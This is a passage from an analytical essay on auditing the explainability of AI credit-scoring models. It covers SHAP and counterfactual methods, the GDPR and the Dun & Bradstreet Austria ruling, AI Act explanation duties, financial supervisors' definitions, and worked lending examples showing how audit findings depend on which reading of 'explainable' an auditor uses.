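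Whether an auditor can repeat an explanation depends on the method and on what the provider records. LIME varies the input at random and SHAP's reference point is a choice, so two auditors who explain the same decision may get different results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that with some methods a small change in the input can lead to a drastically different explanation. For a second auditor to reproduce the first one's results, the provider must record the model version, the explanation method, its settings and any random seed (the number that fixes the random choices), none of which is useful to an applicant.

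Finally, people may be able to override the model's output. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score 10 or more. Suppose loan officers can overturn a refusal, and do so for 10 of the 40 refused men but only 3 of the 60 refused women. The lender then approves 70 men and 43 women. The gap is 27 percentage points, and the model accounts for 20 of them. Even a fully accurate explanation of the model can't account for the other 7, so the auditor also needs a log of who overturned each refusal and why.

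### Who has used explanations so far

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations for the best-known early study of explanations in use. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used them, and most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice. Machine learning engineers were the most common readers of explanations, which they used mainly for debugging. The study lists eight example deployments, five for engineers and three for specialists such as loan officers. None of the interviewees reported deploying global explanations, though some had researched them.

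The study is now a record of early practice, which was far from auditing. Engineers and data scientists used explanations to "audit" models before release, as Bhatt and colleagues put it, but they were largely checking their own work, which doesn't meet ISO's requirement of independence. Banks did audit their models internally, and data scientists in the group that had not yet used explanation methods hoped the methods would help with these audits, for example by showing whether a small change in an input caused an unexpectedly large change in the output.

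One organisation in the study produced SHAP-style explanations for lenders. Customer support staff could use them to tell an applicant, for example, that "55% of the decision was decided by your age". The applicant can't do anything with that figure, but an auditor checking for age discrimination would want it for every applicant.

In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman compares what engineers, the people deploying AI and policymakers want from explanations. Only the policymakers' goals include following regulations and protecting people's agency. Newman concludes from studies published in 2020 that the methods in use mostly served two engineering goals, making sure a model works and improving it.

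*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a day-long workshop that brought some of these groups together. Of the 33 participants, 15 developed machine learning systems, 9 worked in policy, 6 were legal experts and 3 were designers. Mixed groups tried to agree on a definition of explainability but produced several. One was about verifying that a model serves its intended purpose, which is close to auditing. Another was about people and models making better decisions together than either could alone, which an auditor could assess only by observing people at work. A policymaker called the technical community's definition "unsettling" because it meant exposing a model's inner workings without a clear objective.

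The participants also thought an explanation could help some applicants more than others. They discussed software that screens people who apply to rent a flat. Brokers and well-informed applicants would probably use the reasons for a refusal to improve the next application, while already disadvantaged people would go on being refused. An auditor who tested the explanations only on confident, well-informed applicants would miss this. The workshop's list of roles includes neither auditors nor people such systems had refused, so the workshop is better evidence of disagreement among professionals than of what either group needs.

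A more recent survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a project in which they had used explanations, and let them choose several goals. Respondents most often chose trust and understanding patterns in data, at 58.8 per cent each, followed by debugging at 52.9 per cent. Only 8.8 per cent, or three people, chose compliance with regulations. However, about 71 per cent of the respondents worked in universities, so the low figure for compliance is weak evidence about banks. The people Evite and colleagues interviewed treated compliance as a precondition for using AI at all, and one said that explainability was mostly for the regulator. Another, who worked under weaker rules, rarely got questions about how the model worked, so who asks for an explanation evidently depends on who has the power to insist on one.

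Most of the explanations in the survey were for other machine learning specialists (61.8 per cent) or experts in the subject (50 per cent), and the reported audiences do not include auditors or regulators. The respondents' ways of checking explanations would also worry an auditor. Besides those who did not know how to check quality, 14.7 per cent had not tested their explanations and assumed they were correct because they matched expectations. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge was also common (44.1 per cent), but this can mislead when the model is at fault. If a loan model wrongly relies on postcodes, an accurate explanation will surprise an expert, while an inaccurate one that mentions only income and debt will seem right.

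Financial supervisors have much the same needs as auditors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that global explanations matter more to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones more to customers. They report that the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, looked more deeply into explainability where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. It went beyond explanations of single decisions and examined what drove an application's results and how the application behaved under different conditions. In *Project Noor* (2025), BIS and the Hong Kong and British authorities aim to build a prototype that supervisors could use to check the transparency, fairness and robustness of banks' models themselves. The project was still under way in August 2025, and BIS wrote that supervisors had no common, practical playbook for this work.

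### One explanation for everyone

A provider might avoid the conflict by giving everyone what they need in one package. Preece and colleagues propose an "explanation object" with three linked layers. The traceability layer ties the explanation to the model's internal states. The justification layer relates inputs to outputs in terms that people recognise. The assurance layer refers to policies and gives grounds for confidence in the system more generally. For a wildlife camera that has identified a gorilla, they suggest a map of the pixels that mattered, labels for the gorilla's features, and examples showing that the system does not classify humans as gorillas.

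One advantage of this design is that its linked layers would make it harder for a lender to give the applicant one reason and the auditor another. For the refused loan, the object might contain the formula and inputs, the advice about $7,000 of debt and the results of the postcode test. An auditor could check the advice against the formula in a minute.

The assurance layer does not really explain this refusal, because the postcode results come from other applications and would be the same for every applicant. The object also would not record that an officer had overturned a similar refusal the week before, unless the lender added human decisions to it. An auditor would still have to collect the objects for many applicants and compare them.

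Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, recommend more than one kind of explanation for a bank's fraud detector, which screens about 4.2 million card payments a day. They gave five families of explanation methods scores out of 5 for compliance staff, users and developers, and no family scored highest for all three groups. Simple rules extracted from the model scored 5.0 for compliance staff but 2.9 for users, while counterfactuals scored 2.8 for compliance staff and 5.0 for users. The researchers therefore recommend SHAP values for every payment, counterfactuals for payments in dispute or under review, and a new set of rules each week for compliance staff.

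These scores only illustrate the conflict, because Mestre and colleagues derived them from literature-based ratings, not from tests with users or auditors. The compliance score also leaves out faithfulness, which counts only towards the developers' score. A set of rules that misdescribed the model could therefore get the highest compliance score, although an auditor needs an accurate explanation at least as much as a developer does.

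Even when three explanations are packaged together, a requirement to be "explainable" does not specify which of them the provider owes to whom. A lender that supplied only the justification layer could claim to comply. Regulators could resolve this by naming the audience for each explanation, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that most existing requirements for financial firms' models do not distinguish between audiences.

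## What laws, standards and regulators require

European Union law specifies who each explanation is for, but it spreads the duties over two statutes and uses similar words for different duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The AI Act requires technical documentation for regulators, instructions for the companies that use a system, and "clear and meaningful explanations" for the people it affects. A lender could meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others.

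### A credit score in Vienna

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK in the court documents, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK asked D&B for information about the logic involved under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The data protection authority ordered D&B to supply it, and D&B objected that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled against D&B, which had told CK little more than that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. CK then tried to enforce that ruling, which led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

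The Vienna court dealing with enforcement had to determine exactly what information D&B owed CK, so it appointed an expert. The expert said D&B should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, D&B should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after. The court had reason to be suspicious because the information D&B had given CK showed a very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated CK as unable to afford €10 a month.

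The loan model shows why the expert wanted other people's scores. The refused applicant has an income of 5, savings of 0.4 and a debt of 1, and scores 7.2. Suppose the lender falsely tells this applicant that all three count equally, with debt subtracted. A weight of about 1.636 on each would give the right score, because (5 + 0.4 − 1) × 1.636 = 7.2, so the applicant's own record fits the false claim. A second record refutes it. Someone with an income of 4, savings of 1 and a debt of 0.5 would score about 7.4 under the false rule, but the model gives 9. To work out a linear formula with *k* unknown weights, an auditor needs *k* sufficiently different records, and more to check that the formula is linear.

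### What the Court decided

The Court held that D&B must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using CK's personal data to reach the result, and must do so concisely and intelligibly. It based this partly on a comparison of translations of the GDPR. Where the English text has "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese texts have a word closer to "useful", the Romanian "relevant", and the Spanish "significant". Each could have supported a different test. The Court treated the meanings as complementary, so an explanation in effect has to satisfy all of them. This removes an ambiguity but lengthens the list of requirements, and a long enough list can leave a word over-specified.

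The Court avoided that outcome by not requiring a complete explanation. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself, because people could not easily understand either. The Vienna court could, however, find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The loan model's formula is short and simple, and the Court did not say whether such a formula would be enough.

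Applicants must also be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, adds that they should understand how the company used that data.

The lender in the previous section secretly subtracted a point for living in a certain district. Its letters gave applicants true advice about debt but never mentioned addresses. Under the Court's reading, the letters would probably be unlawful, because applicants could not tell from them that the lender had used their address. But only someone who could compare the letters with the model, or test the model, would discover the breach.

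The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, but the Court did not require that CK be able to verify it. An explanation that satisfies the Court may therefore be nearly useless to an auditor. The expert's formula and year of scores would let an auditor recalculate every decision, but they would mean nothing to most applicants.

The Court's ruling on trade secrets is more helpful to official auditors. If a company believes the information it owes contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Supervisory authorities can also demand any information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. A private auditor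 hired by a bank's customers has no such powers. Even officials, when they resolve a trade-secret dispute, decide only how much one person may see, which is a much narrower question than whether the system meets an audit criterion.

### The AI Act's three layers

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's credit. The Act defines "provider" more narrowly than auditors need, as whoever puts a system on the market or into service. Whoever uses the system is the deployer. A lender that builds its own model is both, while one that buys a model is only a deployer.

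*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) divides the Act's explanation duties into three layers. Under Article 11, the provider must document the system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability. An auditor could check this for the loan model by submitting test applications and seeing whether the documented weights reproduce the decisions. The documentation could pass this test even if no applicant had ever received a reason for a decision.

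Articles 13 and 14 concern the people who operate the system. The provider must supply instructions that explain the system's purpose, capabilities and limitations, and how to interpret its outputs and oversee it. Good documentation under Article 11 would not help a loan officer who had never seen it, so an auditor could give officers some cases that the model gets wrong and see whether they notice the errors and know how to override the model.

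According to the text of *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a deployer must explain to the person affected by a decision what part the AI system played in it and what the decision mainly rested on. The duty applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, so it can apply even when a human made the final choice. If a loan officer refuses someone because of a low score and an unpaid phone bill, the explanation should mention both, whereas SHAP values for the score would leave out the bill.

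Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR will therefore cover most fully automated refusals, and Article 86 will matter most where a person weighs the score against other factors. In those cases an explanation of the model explains the least about the decision, so an auditor would have to compare the deployer's letters with the case files, including any notes on why an officer agreed with the model or overruled it.

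BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that the Court's reading of the GDPR should also apply to Article 86 of the AI Act. Both texts use the word "meaningful", which the Court interpreted by asking what people need the information for. BEUC infers that an explanation under Article 86 should let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. It also wants companies to explain decisions without being asked.

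BEUC's argument from purpose is reasonable, but the examples go further than it supports. An explanation given to one person can include whether an officer reviewed the case, but it can't show that the training data were biased without information about many other people, which is audit evidence. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of "the decision taken", which more naturally means the decision about that person. BEUC has asked for official guidelines to settle such points. In July 2026, legislators amended the Act's entry on guidance for high-risk systems to cover Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but not Article 86.

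### Which duties apply, and when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 11, 13 and 14 of the AI Act, along with the other main requirements for high-risk systems. For systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028.

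Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 because the Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it. Its status in practice is less clear, because the right concerns only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A refused applicant could argue that Article 86 depends only on the list in Annex III, which already exists. A lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

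Apart from its prohibitions, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use on the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts those systems from Article 86 too. A lender that started using its model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act, although the GDPR would still cover its fully automated refusals. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Before testing any explanation, an auditor would therefore need to establish when the first unit of that type and model went into service and what has changed since.

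| Requirement | Who owes what to whom | When it applies to credit scoring | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The company processing the data owes the person an account of how it used them | Now | Whether the account names the data used and matches the model's behaviour |
| AI Act, Article 11 | The provider owes regulators technical documentation | From 2 December 2027 | Whether the documentation describes the model in use |
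| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The provider owes deployers instructions and means of oversight | From 2 December 2027 | Whether staff can interpret outputs and override them |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer owes the affected person the system's role and the decision's main elements | Since 2 August 2026, subject to the doubts above | Whether letters agree with case files |

The European Union's legislators gave the late arrival of harmonised standards and alternative guidance as one reason for postponing the duties. They told the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time for the new dates. Harmonised standards are meant to give providers technical ways of complying with the Act, and they could also give auditors something more exact to test than "interpretability".

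### Standards bodies and financial supervisors

Official definitions of explainability and interpretability conflict. In a 2025 paper in a series from the Financial Stability Institute at BIS, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as why a model produced an output, and interpretability as how its inner workings arrived at it. They acknowledge that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reverses the terms, so that explainability covers how a system made a decision, and interpretability covers why it did so and what this means to the user. Asked for an "explainable" loan decision, a bank that followed the BIS paper might report that the applicant had too much debt, while one that followed NIST might provide the formula behind the decision.

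Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect several other definitions. US regulators have defined explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD asks that affected people be able to understand how a system reached its outcome. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines explainability as the extent to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. For the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, it is how well a bank's own staff can understand those workings. A lender that keeps its formula on file but tells applicants only that they were refused could do well under the OCC's definition but would fail the OECD's.

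Supervisors often require explainability without using the word. Model risk rules govern how banks manage the risk that a model is wrong or misused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six such documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States, as they stood in September 2025. Only a couple mentioned explainability, but many of the other provisions depend on it. Boards must understand models well enough to challenge them, and developers must document a model's assumptions and limitations. Validators who did not build the model must judge whether its design makes sense.

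The bank owes these duties to its own board, its validators and its supervisor. An auditor could look for a validation report and for evidence that someone asked a hard question and got an answer. None of the guidelines explicitly covers a bank's responsibility to the customers its models affect, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues regard as a gap.

The rules also lead to different findings on the same model. Suppose a bank buys a credit model from a supplier that will not reveal how it works. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates forbids banks to consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. US guidance lets the bank adjust its validation and rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and observing the outputs. An auditor would have to fail the bank under the Emirati rule but might pass it under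 the US guidance if the tests were good.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think supervisors should sometimes accept less explainability in return for better performance. They would have banks set standards for each use and justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. A model that fell slightly short of those standards could still be acceptable if it clearly and significantly outperformed simpler models and the bank added safeguards, such as frequent stability tests and an automatic cut-off for extreme situations. They suggest allowing such models in calculations of the capital a bank must hold only for certain risks, or limiting how far the models can reduce that requirement.

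This would replace a yes-or-no question with one of degree, which is probably more realistic. An auditor would still need to know how large a shortfall counts as slight and how much better the performance must be, and the paper doesn't define either threshold.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods best fit the AI Act. They chose ten methods that appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys and scored each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. Three properties concern faithfulness: leaving out features that do not matter, including those that do, and covering the model's full rationale. Stability under small changes and resistance to deliberate manipulation concern robustness, while brevity and level of detail concern complexity. ChatGPT proposed the initial scores, and the researchers checked them against the literature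 and changed every one.

A legal expert on the team interpreted which properties each article requires. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The score of method *a* for article *r* is

$$S(a,r)=\frac{1}{|R_r|}\sum_{p\in R_r}\frac{\sum_{s\in p}\lambda_s\,q(a,s)}{\sum_{s\in p}\lambda_s}$$

where *Rᵣ* is the set of property groups the article requires, *λₛ* is the legal weight of property *s*, and *q(a,s)* is the method's score divided by 5. The formula averages the properties within each group and then averages the groups. A filter first removes methods of the wrong kind. Counterfactuals cannot serve for Article 11, for example, because they explain single decisions after the event, whereas the documentation must describe the whole system in advance.

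SHAP came first for all three layers, with 0.80 for Article 86, 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for Article 11. The published property scores give these results for five of the methods under Article 86:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules extracted with the help of SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
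| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Averaging the scores is hard to reconcile with legal duties, because a company cannot normally offset a breach of one mandatory requirement by doing especially well on another. Sovrano and colleagues treat stability as mandatory under Article 86 and give anchors a stability score of 1, meaning that the method lacks it entirely. Anchors still come second because their brevity compensates. If a method had to score at least 3 on every property they consider mandatory for Article 86, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would pass.

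SHAP's own scores are also open to question. It scores 5 out of 5 for including the features that matter, although it can give a sensitive feature an attribution of zero, as it does for income when the applicant's income is average. Lowering that score to 3 would leave SHAP first, at 0.73. Also lowering its stability score from 4 to 2 would drop it to 0.64, behind every other method in the table except LIME. An auditor might well want the second change, since SHAP values depend on the reference point. Sovrano and colleagues found that the rankings held when they varied the legal weights, but they report no such test for the property scores.

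The ranking is also in tension with the Court's judgment. In CK's case, the Court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. Counterfactuals do this, yet DiCE, which generates them, scores well below SHAP. The judgment concerned the GDPR, so this is not a direct contradiction. But if BEUC is right that the same reading applies to Article 86, a bank that chose SHAP for its score might give an explanation further from what the Court suggested.

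Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods. They are more useful as a statement of what each article might require. An auditor can argue much more productively with a table that marks stability as mandatory than with the word "meaningful".

### The case for open wording

Legislators have good reasons to leave such words open. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, a year before the papers that introduced SHAP and proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, so a list of approved methods from that year would have included neither. The broader wording let the Court apply the GDPR to D&B's scoring in 2025 and hold that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining itself. That rule works for a short formula or a neural network. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also see no need for model risk guidelines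 to be specific to one technology, as long as authorities update them regularly.

Courts are slow, however. CK had a favourable ruling in October 2019, but the Court of Justice did not explain what the GDPR required until February 2025, and it left the Vienna court to decide whether information about different data would be enough. Anyone auditing D&B in those five years would have had to guess what the GDPR required. Courts also clarify only the duties that people sue over. A customer who is refused has a reason to sue over an uninformative letter, but little reason to sue over technical documentation that only regulators will see.

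Open wording in a statute is easier to defend when a standard or guideline supplies the specifics, because a standards body can revise the details without new legislation. The EU designed the AI Act to work this way, but had to postpone much of it because the standards were late. Without a standard, auditors have to turn "meaningful" or "interpretable" into criteria themselves.

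## Why an audit criterion needs one meaning

An auditor without a standard might try to skip that step and audit against the word "explainable" as it stands. There is a short argument against doing so:

1. A systematic audit judges a system against a criterion that someone has fixed beforehand.
2. The criterion must lead two competent auditors with the same evidence to the same finding.
3. "The system is explainable" and "the explanation shows that the model uses this feature" both have readings that give opposite findings on one system.

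If all this is right, neither phrase can serve as a criterion until someone chooses a reading. The lender whose staff can read its formula but whose letters contain only the word "refused" could do well under the OCC's definition of "explainable" but would fail the OECD's. The phrase about features needs more argument, because whether a model uses a feature sounds like a plain matter of fact.

### Audits without a fixed criterion

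ISO's guidelines place defining each audit's criteria before selecting its methods and auditors. The order matters because someone who picks the criterion after seeing the evidence can pick one that gives the result they want.

Some well-known audits don't seem to have worked this way. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The formula was secret, so they compared scores with what defendants later did. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. Verma and colleagues call this an empirical audit, which looks for patterns linking a deployed system's inputs and outputs. It was surely worth doing, whether or not anyone had set a pass mark first.

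The journalists, though, measured a difference in error rates, which is a fact about the tool whatever criterion one prefers. The developer disputed the verdict that the tool is biased, and to settle that dispute, people would have to agree on which differences count as bias. Exploratory audits are probably the best way to find out which criteria are worth writing, and explanations can help with these audits, as when LIME showed that the classifier relied on the word "Posting". But a customer or regulator who wants to know whether a system conforms needs to know what it must conform to. The argument therefore applies only to audits that end in a finding of conformity or nonconformity.

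### Professional judgement

Accountants have rules about what can serve as a criterion, including those in ISAE 3000 (Revised), an international standard for reporting on whether something meets stated criteria. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains that reliable criteria allow "reasonably consistent" evaluation by similarly qualified practitioners, and that understandable criteria lead to conclusions that are not open to significantly different interpretations. ICAEW gives the example of customer satisfaction. One person might measure it by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, so the same company could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

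ICAEW suggests that a law is probably too vague to be a criterion by itself if two materially different accounts of the same subject could both count as "properly prepared" under it. Management then has to write a "basis of preparation", which explains how it applied the law and why, and the practitioner's opinion refers to both the law and this document. Choosing a lower level of assurance doesn't solve the problem, because ICAEW holds that criteria unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for every other.

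An accountant might still object, with some justification, that financial audits manage with open standards because trained people fill the gaps with judgement. ICAEW asks for reasonable consistency "within the context of professional judgment", and ISO treats the ability to make reasoned judgements as part of due care. ISO also asks only for similar conclusions, so requiring the same finding every time would be stricter than either source supports.

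Auditors applying a criterion need to be judging the same thing, even if they sometimes disagree about borderline cases. Suppose a criterion requires refusal letters to be in plain language. Two auditors might disagree about the phrase "debt-to-income ratio", but they would agree about most letters. Two auditors who read "explainable" differently, however, can reach opposite findings on a case that neither considers borderline, without either making a mistake. Training and precedent could eventually lead all auditors to read the word the same way, even if nobody wrote that meaning down. This would give the criterion the single meaning it needs, but nothing suggests that it has happened yet.

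### Three main reasons for one refusal

Suppose a criterion requires a refusal letter to state the main reason. This is close to existing law. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, US creditors must tell people the reasons for turning them down and, if they used a credit score, the key factors that lowered it.

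Under SHAP's weight-times-difference rule, the refused applicant (income 5, savings 0.4, debt 1) gets different attributions depending on whom the auditor chooses for comparison:

| Compared with | Income | Savings | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (4, 1, 0.5), score 9 | +2 | −1.8 | −2 | −1.8 |
| Approved applicant (5, 2, 0.5), score 14 | 0 | −4.8 | −2 | −6.8 |

Debt lowers the score most when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but savings lower it most, by a wide margin, when the comparison is with the approved applicant. If the lender cites "too much debt" in its letter, an auditor who uses the average applicant will pass the letter and an auditor who uses the approved applicant will fail it, even though both have the same model, application and letter.

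It doesn't take such a different comparison to change the answer. Keep the reference debt at 0.5 and let *r* be the reference savings. Savings overtake debt as the main reason when

$$3\,(r-0.4) > 4\,(1-0.5), \quad\text{that is, when } r > 1.067$$

The average applicant has savings of $10,000, so another $667 would be enough. Two auditors who both compare with "the average applicant" could disagree because one averaged last year's applicants and the other this year's.

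Income is the main reason if an auditor takes that to mean the single input that needs the smallest percentage change to reverse the decision. Income would have to rise by 28 per cent, compared with a 70 per cent fall in debt or a 233 per cent rise in savings.

Sarpong and Commey regard this kind of dependence as a fault only when the analyst fails to state the reference or presents the result as the only correct one. The effect can be large in other methods too. They cite work on Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for neural networks, in which replacing an all-zero reference with an average one could reverse the sign of most features' attributions.

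The approved applicant seems the better comparison for a refusal letter, because the average applicant scores 9 and would not get a loan either. A developer who wants to know what is unusual about this application would sensibly use the average. An audit criterion could use either comparison, provided that the comparison is specified.

### A model that uses a feature to cancel it out

A small example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether "uses" has a clearer meaning than "main reason". A model has to predict *Y* from two inputs, *X₁* and *X₂*, where *X₂* is independent of *Y* and *X₁* = *Y* − *X₂*. The best linear model adds the inputs, because *X₁* + *X₂* = *Y*.

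To turn this into a lending case, let *Y* be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 otherwise, and let *X₂* be 1 for recent immigrants and 0 for everyone else. *X₁* is a score from a credit bureau that has no foreign records, so it gives recent immigrants one point less than other people who are equally likely to repay. The lender's model adds the point back and approves anyone whose total is 1. Suppose that four kinds of applicant are equally common:

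| Would repay (*Y*) | Recent immigrant (*X₂*) | Bureau score (*X₁*) | Model's output (*X₁* + *X₂*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The lender has a policy that its model must not use immigration status. One auditor tests feature sensitivity. With the bureau score fixed at 0, changing immigration status (*X₂*) from 0 to 1 changes the output from refusal to approval, so this auditor reports nonconformity. Another auditor tests demographic parity. The lender approves half of the recent immigrants and half of everyone else, so this auditor reports conformity.

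Suppose the lender responds to the nonconformity by deleting *X₂* from the model. If the new model approves only people with a bureau score of 1, it approves half of the non-immigrants and no immigrants. If the lender lowers the cut-off to 0, the model approves all the non-immigrants and half of the immigrants. Either way, the new model passes the sensitivity test and fails the parity test, so the two auditors swap findings. It is also right about only 75 per cent of applicants, whereas the old model was right about all of them.

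A cautious policy might demand that the model pass both tests. To pass the sensitivity test, it must decide on the bureau score alone. Let *f*(*x*) be the share of applicants it approves among those with bureau score *x*. Non-immigrants have scores of 0 or 1, and immigrants have scores of −1 or 0, so equal approval rates require

$$\frac{f(0)+f(1)}{2}=\frac{f(-1)+f(0)}{2}, \quad\text{and hence } f(1)=f(-1)$$

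But everyone with a score of 1 would repay and everyone with a score of −1 would not. Any model that treats the two groups alike is correct for half of all applicants, which is no better than chance. Requiring both readings at once would rule out every useful model of this lender's customers.

Sensitivity and parity are not the only possible readings of "uses", either:

| What "uses immigration status" might mean | What happens | Does the model use it? |
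|---|---|---|
| Changing the entry on the form, with the bureau score fixed, can change the decision | A refusal becomes an approval | Yes |
| Retraining the model without the entry makes it less accurate | Accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent | Yes |
| The two groups get loans at different rates | Half of each group gets a loan | No |
| Changing the person's status, and letting the bureau score change with it, changes the decision | The two changes cancel out | No |

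Haufe and colleagues say that such examples call into question the notion of a model "using a feature". That may be too strong, since each row of the table is a sound notion with a definite answer. The trouble is that the same phrase is used for all four notions. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know that *X₂* is useful, while a regulator wants to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions. In this case, using the attribute may protect immigrants from the bureau's error.

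### Suppressor variables and the statistical association property

Statisticians call *X₂* a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to what the model predicts, but it improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another input. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may need to know a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high.

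They propose a test for attribution methods, which they call the statistical association property. A method has the property if a non-zero attribution always indicates that the feature is statistically associated with the target:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Here *eⱼ* is the attribution of feature *j* (ignoring random error), and the crossed-out symbol means "not independent of". In the lending case, a method with this property must give immigration status an attribution of zero.

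SHAP can attribute some or all of a refusal to immigration status. For an applicant who is not an immigrant, has a bureau score of 0 and would not repay, the model outputs 0. Its average output is 0.5, so SHAP has −0.5 to divide between the features. If the analyst fills in unrevealed features from the whole population, SHAP assigns all of the −0.5 to immigration status and nothing to the bureau score. A refusal letter based on these numbers would list not being a recent immigrant as the only reason. If the analyst uses only people who match the applicant on the features already revealed, SHAP assigns −0.25 to each feature, including immigration status.

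In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for how popular methods behave in a slightly more realistic problem with two correlated features. Most of the methods gave the suppressor a non-zero importance. Haufe and colleagues' list of methods without the property includes Shapley values, both versions of SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals and Integrated Gradients. In the simulations of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), anchors also gave suppressors importance. Choosing a simple model doesn't help, because a linear model gives the suppressor a weight too, and in the lending case both weights are 1.

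Some methods have the property. The Pattern method relates the output of a linear model to each feature separately. In the lending case, the output has no correlation with immigration status, so Pattern gives that feature a score of zero. PatternGAM and PatternLocal extend the idea to some non-linear models and have the property under stated conditions.

An auditor should not conclude that Pattern is right and SHAP is wrong. If the audit rule forbids the model from being sensitive to certain features, the auditor would want to know about *X₂*, and Pattern would not show it. The property is also quite weak. A method that gave every feature zero would have it, and so could a method that gave importance to a postcode the model ignores, as long as postcodes are associated with repayment. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient for their purposes, which include checking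 models, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to change in the world.

It is uncertain how often suppressors mislead anyone in practice. Haufe and colleagues say suppressors are widespread in real data, but according to the simulation study, their effect on explanations is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. The argument about criteria needs only one realistic case, but the frequency matters to an auditor deciding how much to worry.

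### Whether the methods are just unreliable

A sceptic could still think that most disagreements between explanations come from bad methods, which researchers will eventually replace. For some years the main evidence on this question was *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), for which Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, not that the numbers differed. All but one thought that numbers from different methods were not directly comparable.

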